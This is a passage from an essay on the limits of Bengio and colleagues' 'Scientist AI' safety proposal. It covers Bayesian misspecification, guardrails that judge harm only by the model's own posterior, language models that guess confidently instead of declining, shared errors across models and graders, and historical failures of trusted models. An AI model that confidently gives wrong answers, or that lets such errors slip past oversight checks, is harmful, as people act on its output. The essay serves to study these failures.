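The data have made the predictor worse. Before the first flip, its averaged answer was 50%, which is exactly right. After 10,000 flips, it is usually close to either 40% or 60%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because each theory's posterior keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Bengio and colleagues show this with a general version of the example in the 2024 paper.

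When none of a predictor's theories is true, the posterior usually concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as the statistician Robert Berk showed under certain conditions in 1966. Closeness here means relative entropy, which measures how far, on average, the logarithm of the probability a theory gives to the data falls below the logarithm of the true probability. The two coin theories are equally close to the truth, so Berk's result does not determine how the posterior divides between them. If the predictor also considered a 55% theory, the posterior would settle on it, and the answer would be wrong by five percentage points instead of ten.

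A theory can fit the available data closely and still be far from the truth on the question that matters. Suppose engineers test flood pumps one at a time and find that each fails on 1% of days. The predictor is perfectly calibrated about single pumps, but all its theories treat the pumps as independent, so it expects three pumps at the same site to fail together on one day in a million. Half of the failures actually come from power cuts, and the three pumps will share a power supply. They will therefore fail together on about 0.5% of days, 5,000 times as often as predicted.

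Bayesian model comparison has also been overconfident in real applications. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, showed that when competing models are nearly equally wrong, the posterior tends to put high probability on one and very little on the others. They suggest that this is a major reason biologists often get implausibly high probabilities for particular evolutionary trees, and warn that the method may become overconfident before it becomes reliable. Oelrich and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found overconfidence in two prominent applications in economics and neuroscience, and noted that a moderate change in the data can easily shift the posterior to a different model.

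Misspecification can also harm Bayesian inference in very simple problems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which some measurements were noisier than others, then analysed them with standard linear models, which assume equal noise throughout. Although the data contained no outliers, the posterior kept moving to worse models with more terms as the sample grew.

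### Can the predictor consider every theory?

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor can include the true theory among those it considers. Its theories are computer programs with no limit on length, which they argue can express any known scientific model. The prior falls exponentially with a program's length but never reaches zero.

This reply is strong when the data distinguish the theories. Suppose the predictor also considers the theory that the coin is fair, but gives it a prior 2^100 (about 10^30) times smaller than each of the others' priors, as if it took 100 more bits to write down. The fair-coin theory would still typically overtake both of the others after about 4,000 flips, and after 10,000 it would have almost all of the posterior.

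The harm bound, by contrast, divides by the true theory's prior multiplied by δ. With a prior of 2^−100 and δ at 0.01, the divisor is about 10^−32, far too small for the original bound to be useful in practice. For the tighter bound, nearly every theory would have to stay on the list, including absurdly pessimistic ones.

Unlimited data also does not help when theories make the same predictions about all of it and differ only about conditions that nobody has tested. The ratio of their posteriors then stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The 2024 paper gives the example of one theory that predicts when harm will occur and another that predicts when someone will record it. No amount of data can separate them as long as the records are accurate, but their predictions differ if someone tampers with the records. Similarly, a theory with one extra nuclear reaction, like the one scientists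 overlooked before Castle Bravo, might take 20 more bits to write down. It would then get about a millionth of the simpler theory's weight until somebody ran the test.

No computer can average over every possible program. Scientist AI would instead use a component called the Explainer to propose a small set of statements relevant to each question, and the predictor would average over those. A hazard that the Explainer never proposes would not affect that average, however high its prior probability.

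Bengio and colleagues propose widening safety margins and withholding answers to deal with approximation errors. These measures are less useful against misspecification, because a misspecified predictor may still be confident. In the coin example, it is usually more than 99% sure of its theory. A margin of ten percentage points would cover the error, but one can't tell from the posterior that such a wide margin is necessary.

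Keeping unlikely theories on the list is more promising, but a guardrail can still drop a theory it should keep. If α is 0.00001, it would drop the less favoured coin theory in about three-quarters of runs of 10,000 flips. If heads meant harm and only the 40% theory remained, even the most cautious prediction would underestimate the chance of harm.

### Safety relative to the posterior

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write P_n for the posterior after n pieces of data and P* for the unknown true distribution. Their safety theorem measures harm using P_n, and they leave open whether P_n adequately reflects the relevant hazards. P_n can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. More computing power should bring the trained predictor closer to P_n, but it does not bring P_n closer to P*.

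The paper's definition of caution has the same limitation. A predictor counts as incautious if it assigns near certainty where P_n does not, for example if it reports more than 99% when P_n is below 98%. If P_n is 99.9% but the true frequency is 50%, a predictor that reports 99.9% does not count as incautious.

The safety argument also assumes that a guardrail would keep the total risk within limits if it used P_n exactly. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. If the guardrail released 100 answers and each raised the odds of a disaster by 5%, together they could raise the odds about 130-fold. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the system must check or assume that the total stays acceptable for the harm in question, but even a successful check would measure the total by P_n.

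Measuring safety by P_n suits the theorem's purpose, because no forecaster can be expected to warn of a hazard that neither its evidence nor its assumptions suggest. A predictor that matches P_n also isn't deceiving anyone and has no reason to resist correction if P_n turns out to be wrong. Misspecification therefore matters little for reading B, which concerns people losing control to a hostile AI. It is a more serious problem for reading A, because an honest predictor could still tell millions of people that something dangerous is safe.

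### Proposed repairs

Statisticians have proposed several ways to stop a posterior from becoming too confident. Grünwald and van Ommen use a tempered posterior, which raises the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(theory | data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data | theory)^η

With η = 1, this is the ordinary Bayes' rule. With η = 0.01, 10,000 coin flips count as much as 100. If heads outnumber tails by 80, the posterior of the 60% theory is then about 58%, and the averaged prediction is about 52%, close to the truth. However, the predictor also learns more slowly when one of its theories is right. If the coin did land heads 60% of the time, an ordinary posterior would typically reach 99% after about 57 flips, while the tempered one would need about 5,700. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore propose the Safe Bayesian method, which learns η from the data.

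*Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) studies a method called BayesBag, which randomly resamples the original dataset many times, calculates a posterior for each new dataset, and averages the posteriors. In the coin example, tails outnumber heads in some of the new datasets even if heads were slightly ahead in the original, so the average is less extreme. If heads were ahead by 80, BayesBag would give the 60% theory a probability of about 79%. It would give a wrong theory more than 99% probability in about 2% of runs, compared with 91% for the ordinary posterior.

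*Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* instead weights models by comparing each one with a more flexible reference model. This tends to spread the weight over a greater variety of models, which should reduce overconfidence as long as the reference model describes the data well.

These methods can help when a predictor is too confident about which of its theories is best, but they cannot add a possibility that all of its theories leave out. The pump theories all treat failures as independent, so the predicted chance of three pumps failing together stays at about one in a million however a method weights the theories. The reference model in the D-probabilities approach might include the missing possibility, but single-pump tests would provide no evidence of a shared power supply.

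Statisticians don't have a general solution either. A blog post with the same title as the paper by Oelrich and colleagues, *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), described the field as still lacking "some sort of meta-Bayes" that would work for both separate models and continuous ranges of them. The 2026 version of Scientist AI targets the ordinary posterior. Its designers could probably use a tempered one without giving the predictor a stake in the outcome, since a tempered posterior also depends only on the prior and fixed data. But they would have to rework the accuracy argument, which assumes the ordinary posterior is the target.

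Dawid's more practical answer was that miscalibration was harmless in a constructed system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because people would use it tentatively and would modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflicted with reality. The advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which theory is missing. Engineers who installed the three pumps would probably see them fail together within a year or two, although the predictor expected this about once in 2,700 years. They could correct the model and add a second power supply if the failure had only flooded a basement, but if the pumps were all that protected a city, the city might flood before they discovered the mistake.

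## How often AI models are confidently wrong, and whether people act on it

An error like the one about the flood pumps does the most damage when many systems make it and nobody overrules them. Researchers have measured how often AI models make confident errors, how often different models make the same error, and how often people follow wrong advice, though usually in separate experiments.

### Errors far from the training data

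Bayesian averaging can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when one of the theories it considers would have done well. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of training a neural network to classify small photographs. Ordinary training finds a single set of weights, the numbers that determine the network's output. The Bayesian version averages the predictions of many sets, in proportion to their posterior probability. On normal photographs, the Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate. On heavily pixelated ones, it got 44% right, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

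The cause is easiest to see with images of handwritten digits, which always have black corners. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to the corner pixels never affect the answer during training, and the training data contain no information about what those weights should be. Ordinary training pushes them towards zero, while a Bayesian network draws them at random from the prior. If fog brightens the corners of a new image, they have almost no effect on the ordinary network's answer, but the Bayesian network multiplies them by random numbers. In one test with fog, a Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a group of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

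This problem differs from misspecification because a good set of weights was available, but the data were not enough to identify it. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that keeps weights small wherever the training images do not vary. Their networks were tiny by 2026 standards, and these tests measured accuracy rather than confidence.

AI weather models provide more recent evidence. They are close to pure predictors because they learn from archives of past weather. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that leading AI models did worse than a physics-based model when heat, cold or wind broke local records. The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the new record. One of the researchers said in a statement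 from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models are indispensable for the most extreme events until AI models improve. One proposed remedy is to train AI models on simulated extremes.

By October, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) had challenged that conclusion in *Beyond the record*, pointing out that the earlier study tested models that give a single forecast. Suppose that on some days the high is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C. A model that minimises expected squared error will forecast 41°C for those days. Someone who checks only the days that reached 44°C will find the forecast three degrees too low every time, even though it was the best single forecast by expected squared error.

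Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI models that produce a range of possible outcomes. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the models' errors beyond the old records were 18% to 34% lower than those of a leading physics-based system that also gives a range. For heat far beyond the records, they were 55% to 62% lower. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI models forecast record heat better and were better calibrated about extremes, and confirmed this with measurements from weather stations.

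The AI models did better than the physics-based system but were still not well calibrated. Two of the four forecast heat far beyond the records more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two only about two-thirds as often. The physics-based system forecast it about eight times as often as it occurred. These ratios are based on only 28 observations of such heat, some of them probably from the same heatwave. The results for wind were more mixed.

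In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, an AI model called FGN predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based system did. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, so a coastal town might know a storm was coming but prepare for a weaker one.

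*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a harsher experiment, in which researchers removed the strongest cyclones from a model's training data. The model then could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most severe kind. This is compatible with the good results for heat because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, weather that breaks a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. A model trained without strong cyclones has no similar examples to learn from. A catastrophe without precedent anywhere would be more like the missing cyclones than like a local heat record.

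### Language models that guess

Researchers can measure how often a language model guesses when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

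Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answers 58% of the questions correctly, which leaves 420 out of every 1,000. Its rate is 11%, so it answers about 46 of those 420 wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 374. It is therefore wrong on about 5% of all the questions.

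The test also has a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 implies that it answers about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. It answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A doctor might prefer Opus if they can check every answer, but otherwise Carbon might be safer.

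Artificial Analysis (2025) blames much of this guessing on tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones. Guessing can only raise a model's score on such tests, so developers who want high scores have little reason to discourage it. More accurate models do not necessarily guess less. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's test, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The test has since changed, so these figures are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

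None of these language models is goal-free, so their results are useful evidence about error and trust but cannot show how often a system like Scientist AI would guess.

Another way to measure overconfidence is to ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they had to guess the age at which somebody would die and estimate the chance of being within a year of the truth. Their average estimate was 34%, but the real chance was below 10%.

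Models that reason at length before answering judged their own accuracy much better on this task. Across all difficulty levels, they gave their guesses an average 53.5% chance of being close enough, and 54.2% were. The other models gave theirs an average 66.5% chance, and 52.8% were. Language models are therefore not inherently overconfident, though a good average can hide errors on the hardest questions.

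Some of the overconfidence comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models and found that this training makes calibration worse. The models were also up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared to come from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence reduced the overconfidence without retraining. The result on instruction tuning is mildly encouraging for Scientist AI, whose design leaves out that training, but the experiments used standard test questions, not unprecedented situations.

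### When models make the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI tools to recognise pneumonia, and a new strain appears that each tool has a 1% chance of missing. If the tools fail independently, about ten hospitals will miss the strain. The chance that more than 20 will miss it is below one in 500, and the chance that all 1,000 will miss it is one in 10^2000.

If every hospital uses the same tool, there is a 99% chance that none of them misses the strain and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of failures is still ten, but when only ten hospitals miss the strain, the other 990 can warn them and take some of their patients. When all 1,000 miss it, no hospital is left to do either. Comparing only the average number of failures would not reveal this difference.

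Buying tools from different suppliers helps only if the tools have different flaws. If half of each hospital's 1% risk came from a flaw common to all the tools, the chance of every hospital failing at once would still be about 0.5%.

Language models from different companies share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

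Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors will be common to all of them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others could outvote it.

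AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and have no overall bias, averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by about 53% when their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only about 15% when it is 0.77. A government that consulted all three models would therefore get little more protection against error than it would from consulting one.

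Shared errors also make AI models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. A model that checks another model's safety predictions would have the same weakness, even if both models were honest.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each company uses a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 companies, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the companies had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of shared error, because some applicants were probably a poor match and any sensible company would have turned them down. Still, applying elsewhere would not help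 an applicant whom the models misjudged in the same way.

### Whether people catch the error

A shared error does less harm if people notice it. Much of the experimental evidence on whether they do comes from medicine, where researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and compare their decisions with the correct diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments, an older study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

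| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment gives strong evidence that wrong advice can override a specialist's judgement. It does not show how often this happens in hospitals, where users might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. They would keep trusting a tool that was wrong once in a thousand cases, and would get little practice at spotting its errors.

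Larger studies, and studies of newer technology, have found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 health professionals, but wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than they were with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which an advanced language model swayed physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong.

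The same review distinguishes between following bad advice and failing to act because the AI gave no warning. The radiologists in Dratsch's study made the first kind of error. The hospitals that missed the new pneumonia strain would make the second, which may be harder to prevent because doctors have no suspicious advice to question.

Doctors do not always defer to AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Those physicians apparently used good advice too little. Teaching people to distrust AI in general could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

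Specialists can catch a model's errors when they supervise it. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists who used AMIE but kept responsibility for the final assessment caught most of these, and the combination made fewer errors overall. Some of the hallucinations were easy to check, such as a finding that AMIE attributed to a heart scan report, which a doctor could read to see that it did not mention the finding. A suggestion about a mammogram is harder to check, because a radiologist who doubts it has only the same ambiguous image to look at again.

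Training also seems to help. In a simulation of breast cancer risk assessment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that doctors further along in their radiology training had about 11 times lower odds of being misled. Only 20 doctors took part, so the true effect could be much smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to advice when it is hard to verify, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Making advice easier to check is therefore a better remedy than adding an explanation.

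If the shared pneumonia tool failed at all 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital's doctors caught the error as often as Dratsch's very experienced radiologists gave the right rating, about 455 hospitals would recognise the new strain. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, only 198 would. Even 198 could be enough to alert the rest if there was time. But officers judging whether a radar signal is an incoming missile may have only minutes to decide, which is too little time for anyone elsewhere to discover the mistake and warn them.

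### When an error becomes a catastrophe

An honest error by an AI model is most likely to become a catastrophe when many people rely on the same wrong output, they trust it, it takes effect quickly, and the harm can't be reversed. For example, a model might give a 99.9% chance that a new variety of wheat will resist a dangerous fungus, but be wrong because its training data contain nothing like the strain that is about to spread.

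Most wheat-growing countries will make the same error if they use this predictor, or others with the same gap in their data. If half of them planted other varieties, that half would lose less of its harvest and could export grain to the rest.

The change is fast if farmers plant the new wheat everywhere before anyone can find out that it is vulnerable. Even a change that takes five years is fast if the fungus appears in the sixth. A more gradual introduction could reveal the problem in one province in time to save the others.

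The predictor's high confidence could lead seed agencies to trust its error and skip their own field trials or dismiss bad results. The medical experiments make this plausible, though an agency with months to decide should be better at catching a mistake than a radiologist with many scans to read.

A mistake is irreversible if people cannot repair the damage before it becomes catastrophic. After a failed harvest, farmers can plant a different variety the next year, but that will not feed anyone this winter if too little grain is in storage. With enough grain in reserve, the same failed harvest would be expensive but not catastrophic.

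These conditions are matters of degree, and a catastrophe does not always require all four. Sharing matters less when a single decision affects everyone, since one false warning could lead one government to start a nuclear war. None of the four depends on whether the predictor has goals.

The conditions also tend to occur together. A predictor with a long record of accuracy attracts more users. They see less reason to pay for field trials whose results have always matched its forecasts, and they may act on those forecasts sooner. Greater accuracy makes failure less likely, but it can also make the eventual failure larger. Irreversibility is the easiest condition to control without improving the predictor, because a country can store a year's grain and some older seed however reliable the forecasts have been.

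## Disasters and near-disasters caused by trusted predictive models

The failed wheat harvest is imaginary, but governments and banks have made grave decisions using real models that were wrong and had no goals. These models were much simpler than today's AI systems, but the cases are still useful evidence because they show why people trusted a prediction, what it left out and how the mistake was discovered.

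### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, but its designers had predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. Nielsen explains that the lithium they had expected to be inert turned into tritium, which is a fusion fuel.

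Most accounts blame this mistake for the radiation that reached the islands nearby. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history based on official records, disputes this. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent the organisers an upper limit on the yield that was high enough to allow for 15 megatons. The organisers used the most probable yield when they protected equipment, but the maximum when they protected people. The error in the yield was therefore within their safety margin.

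A separate model predicted where the radioactive debris would fall, and its error caused more of the damage. The model treated the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that reached the base of the stratosphere. The organisers expected any debris above that height to stay up so long that it would be thinly spread and much less radioactive when it landed. They had some evidence for this from Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris.

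The organisers knew their data were limited, so they added three safety factors. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included smaller particles, which doubled the danger area, and widened that area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. A scientist who had directed the sampling aircraft at the Mike test reported that debris might have fallen from the top of its cloud, but the organisers saw this as more of an academic question than a safety problem.

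The top of Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and heavy particles fell out of it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout reached the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles from the explosion. Those islands were uninhabited, but about 665 people elsewhere on nearby atolls received excessive doses, as did the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. American forces evacuated three atolls.

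The three safety factors enlarged quantities already in the model but did not add the part of the cloud it left out. Kunkle and Ristvet redraw the danger area to allow for the cloud's real width, and the new area includes both Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll, Rongerik. They argue that the islands would have been contaminated even if the bomb had yielded only 6 megatons. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, so he is not a neutral judge of its designers. But a 7-megaton test later that spring supports the argument, because it produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes.

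Analysts identified the mistake within a week because radiation readings from the islands contradicted the forecast. The test series continued, with better measurements of fallout at sea. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

### The Newfoundland cod

Fisheries scientists use a model called a stock assessment to estimate the number of cod in an ocean from catches and surveys. Officials use these estimates to set catch limits. For northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador, the estimates were too high for many years.

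An international commission introduced catch limits in the 1970s, but overestimated how many cod there were and how fast the stock was growing. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, the total weight of cod large enough to catch fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977, though part of that decline came before the limits. Canada then took control of most of the fishery and made its own optimistic assessments.

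*Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) describes two ways that overly optimistic predictions about fish stocks lead to overfishing. Optimistic long-term forecasts encourage people to build too many boats and processing plants, and optimistic yearly assessments lead officials to set the catch limit too high. For example, if officials want boats to take a fifth of the fish each year and the model estimates the stock at a million tonnes, they allow a catch of 200,000 tonnes. If the sea holds only 500,000 tonnes, the boats take two-fifths of the fish without exceeding the limit.

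One common explanation for the overestimates is that scientists relied too much on how quickly commercial boats caught fish. Skippers go where the fish are, so their catches can stay high while the stock shrinks. If a fleet fishes out ten equal shoals one at a time, a day's catch from the tenth is as large as one from the first, and a model that treats catch rates as proportional to abundance shows no decline even though nine shoals are gone. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* warns that researchers have not validated every supposed lesson of the collapse with data, and re-estimates the historical stock to test this explanation.

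People had other reasons not to question the stock estimates. A witness told a Canadian House of Commons committee that meetings in the 1980s were mostly about how each region could get a bigger share of the fish, not about the state of the stock. A high estimate made those arguments easier to settle because every region could have more.

On 2 July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which had been the most important on Canada's east coast. Owens reports in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* that the closure put 30,000 people out of work. The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, expected the stock to recover within two years, but Schrank and Roy found that it had not recovered after twenty years.

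### Credit ratings before 2008

The credit models of the 2000s influenced banks and investors around the world, while the cod model had served one group of officials. Lenders pooled thousands of mortgages and sold securities that entitled investors to the repayments. They divided each pool into slices, called tranches, so that if borrowers stopped paying, the lowest tranche lost money first. The lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled many of them, divided the new pool in the same way, and called the result a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO.

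Rating agencies gave their top rating, triple-A, to much of each collateralized debt obligation (CDO), although CDOs consisted mainly of low-rated tranches of other securities. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that triple-A tranches typically made up 70% to 85% of such deals. The agencies justified these ratings with models based on the assumption that the securities in a pool were unlikely to default together.

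The risk to the top tranche depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a pool contains 100 securities, each with a 5% chance of failing, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 fail. If they fail independently, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose house prices have a one in 20 chance of falling across the country, and half the securities fail if that happens. The average chance of failure can still be 5%, but the top tranche now has about a one in 20 chance of losing money. The model of the flood pumps failed in the same way.

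*The CDO Machine*, from the official US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes how Moody's, one of the three leading rating agencies, estimated the correlations between mortgage securities. A former manager there says that Moody's had no good model for them, so staff "made them up" by asking analysts how related they thought the securities were. Moody's later based its estimates on data, but the data came from years when house prices rose and few borrowers fell behind. Its model treated two mortgage securities as less likely to fail together than two securities backed by credit card debt or car loans. Moody's also relied on its own earlier ratings of the securities instead of examining the underlying mortgages, so any error in those ratings carried over to the CDO's rating.

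Investors trusted the ratings partly because they rarely changed. Every sales brochure the inquiry examined compared the stability of these ratings favourably with that of corporate bonds. One CDO manager said this consistency had lulled him and many other investors. Several of the largest banks trusted the models enough to keep the supposedly safest tranches themselves.

House prices then fell nationwide, and the securities failed together. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been rated triple-A. Benmelech and Dlugosz count $520 billion in crisis-related losses at the major institutions they list, of which $218 billion came from CDOs of this kind. Investors stopped buying, so the value of new CDOs of all kinds fell from $503 billion in 2007 to $53 billion in 2008. After the crash, Moody's raised its assumed correlation between the assets to two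 to three times the earlier level.

Some people at the agencies had noticed the problem earlier. Moody's gave the former manager permission to check whether its assumptions held for the securities inside a few CDOs, but a contract dispute prevented him from buying the software he needed. A US Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that both Moody's and its rival S&P knew by 2006 that their ratings were inaccurate. They improved their models but did not apply the new versions to securities they had already rated, which delayed thousands of downgrades.

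### The KGB's measure of Soviet strength

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began using a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet power with American power. The program may have been fairly accurate about what it measured. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was partly declassified in 2015, describes how it worked.

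The program combined 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a surprise attack at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The experts regarded 40 as a critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

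These numbers measured strength, but the leaders wanted to know whether the United States would attack. To get from one to the other, the KGB's analysts assumed that a decisively stronger America might be tempted to strike first. More data on Soviet budgets or American missiles could make the score more accurate, but could not test this assumption. The score may have been reasonable. American simulations of a similar model suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their plans required.

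Several things made the program persuasive. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that the balance of power had become too complicated to assess without such a model. About 200 employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo is said to have received monthly reports. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the calculation's scientific appearance also appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

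In 1981, Soviet intelligence went on alert, and its officers abroad began looking for signs that the West was preparing an attack. A CIA (1997) study concluded that the Soviet fear was more genuine than propaganda, while the National Security Archive thinks it was both. In November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Soviet doctrine favoured striking first if an attack seemed imminent, so a false belief about American plans could have started the war that the intelligence effort was meant to help prevent.

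There was no war. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of the Soviet alert and did not respond. According to the review, they were right not to respond but acted on instinct, without guidance. US intelligence agencies also misread the situation, twice telling the president in 1984, with great confidence, that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war.

The review's main advice was to consider how harmful different mistakes would be as well as how likely they were. Suppose analysts had thought it 80% likely that the Soviet alarm was propaganda. Wrongly treating the alarm as genuine might have meant cancelling an exercise for nothing, while wrongly dismissing it might have led to an accidental nuclear war. The less likely explanation, that the alarm was genuine, should then have had more influence on what they did.

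It is uncertain how much the program contributed to the war scare. A partly censored passage in the review mentions a Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the review found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the program, or that anyone had connected it to military operations. The war scare is therefore weaker evidence than Castle Bravo that a model can cause a disaster, though it shows how a numerical score can make an existing fear seem objective.

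### The false alarm of September 1983

Six weeks before Able Archer, on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors.

The system classified a signal as a launch that had already happened, which is detection rather than forecasting. The case belongs with the others because people had to decide whether to believe an automated judgement that might start a war.

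Petrov had reasons, independent of the satellites, to doubt the alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system was also new, and its satellites did not fully cover the American missile fields until 1983. None of this proved that the alarm was false, and he later admitted that he had not been sure.

Nielsen credits Petrov with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange, which may be too strong because Petrov could not launch anything himself. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believes that probably no more than three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But those leaders already feared a surprise attack, and if they had received a confirmed warning, they might have had ten minutes or less to decide.

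### How the cases compare

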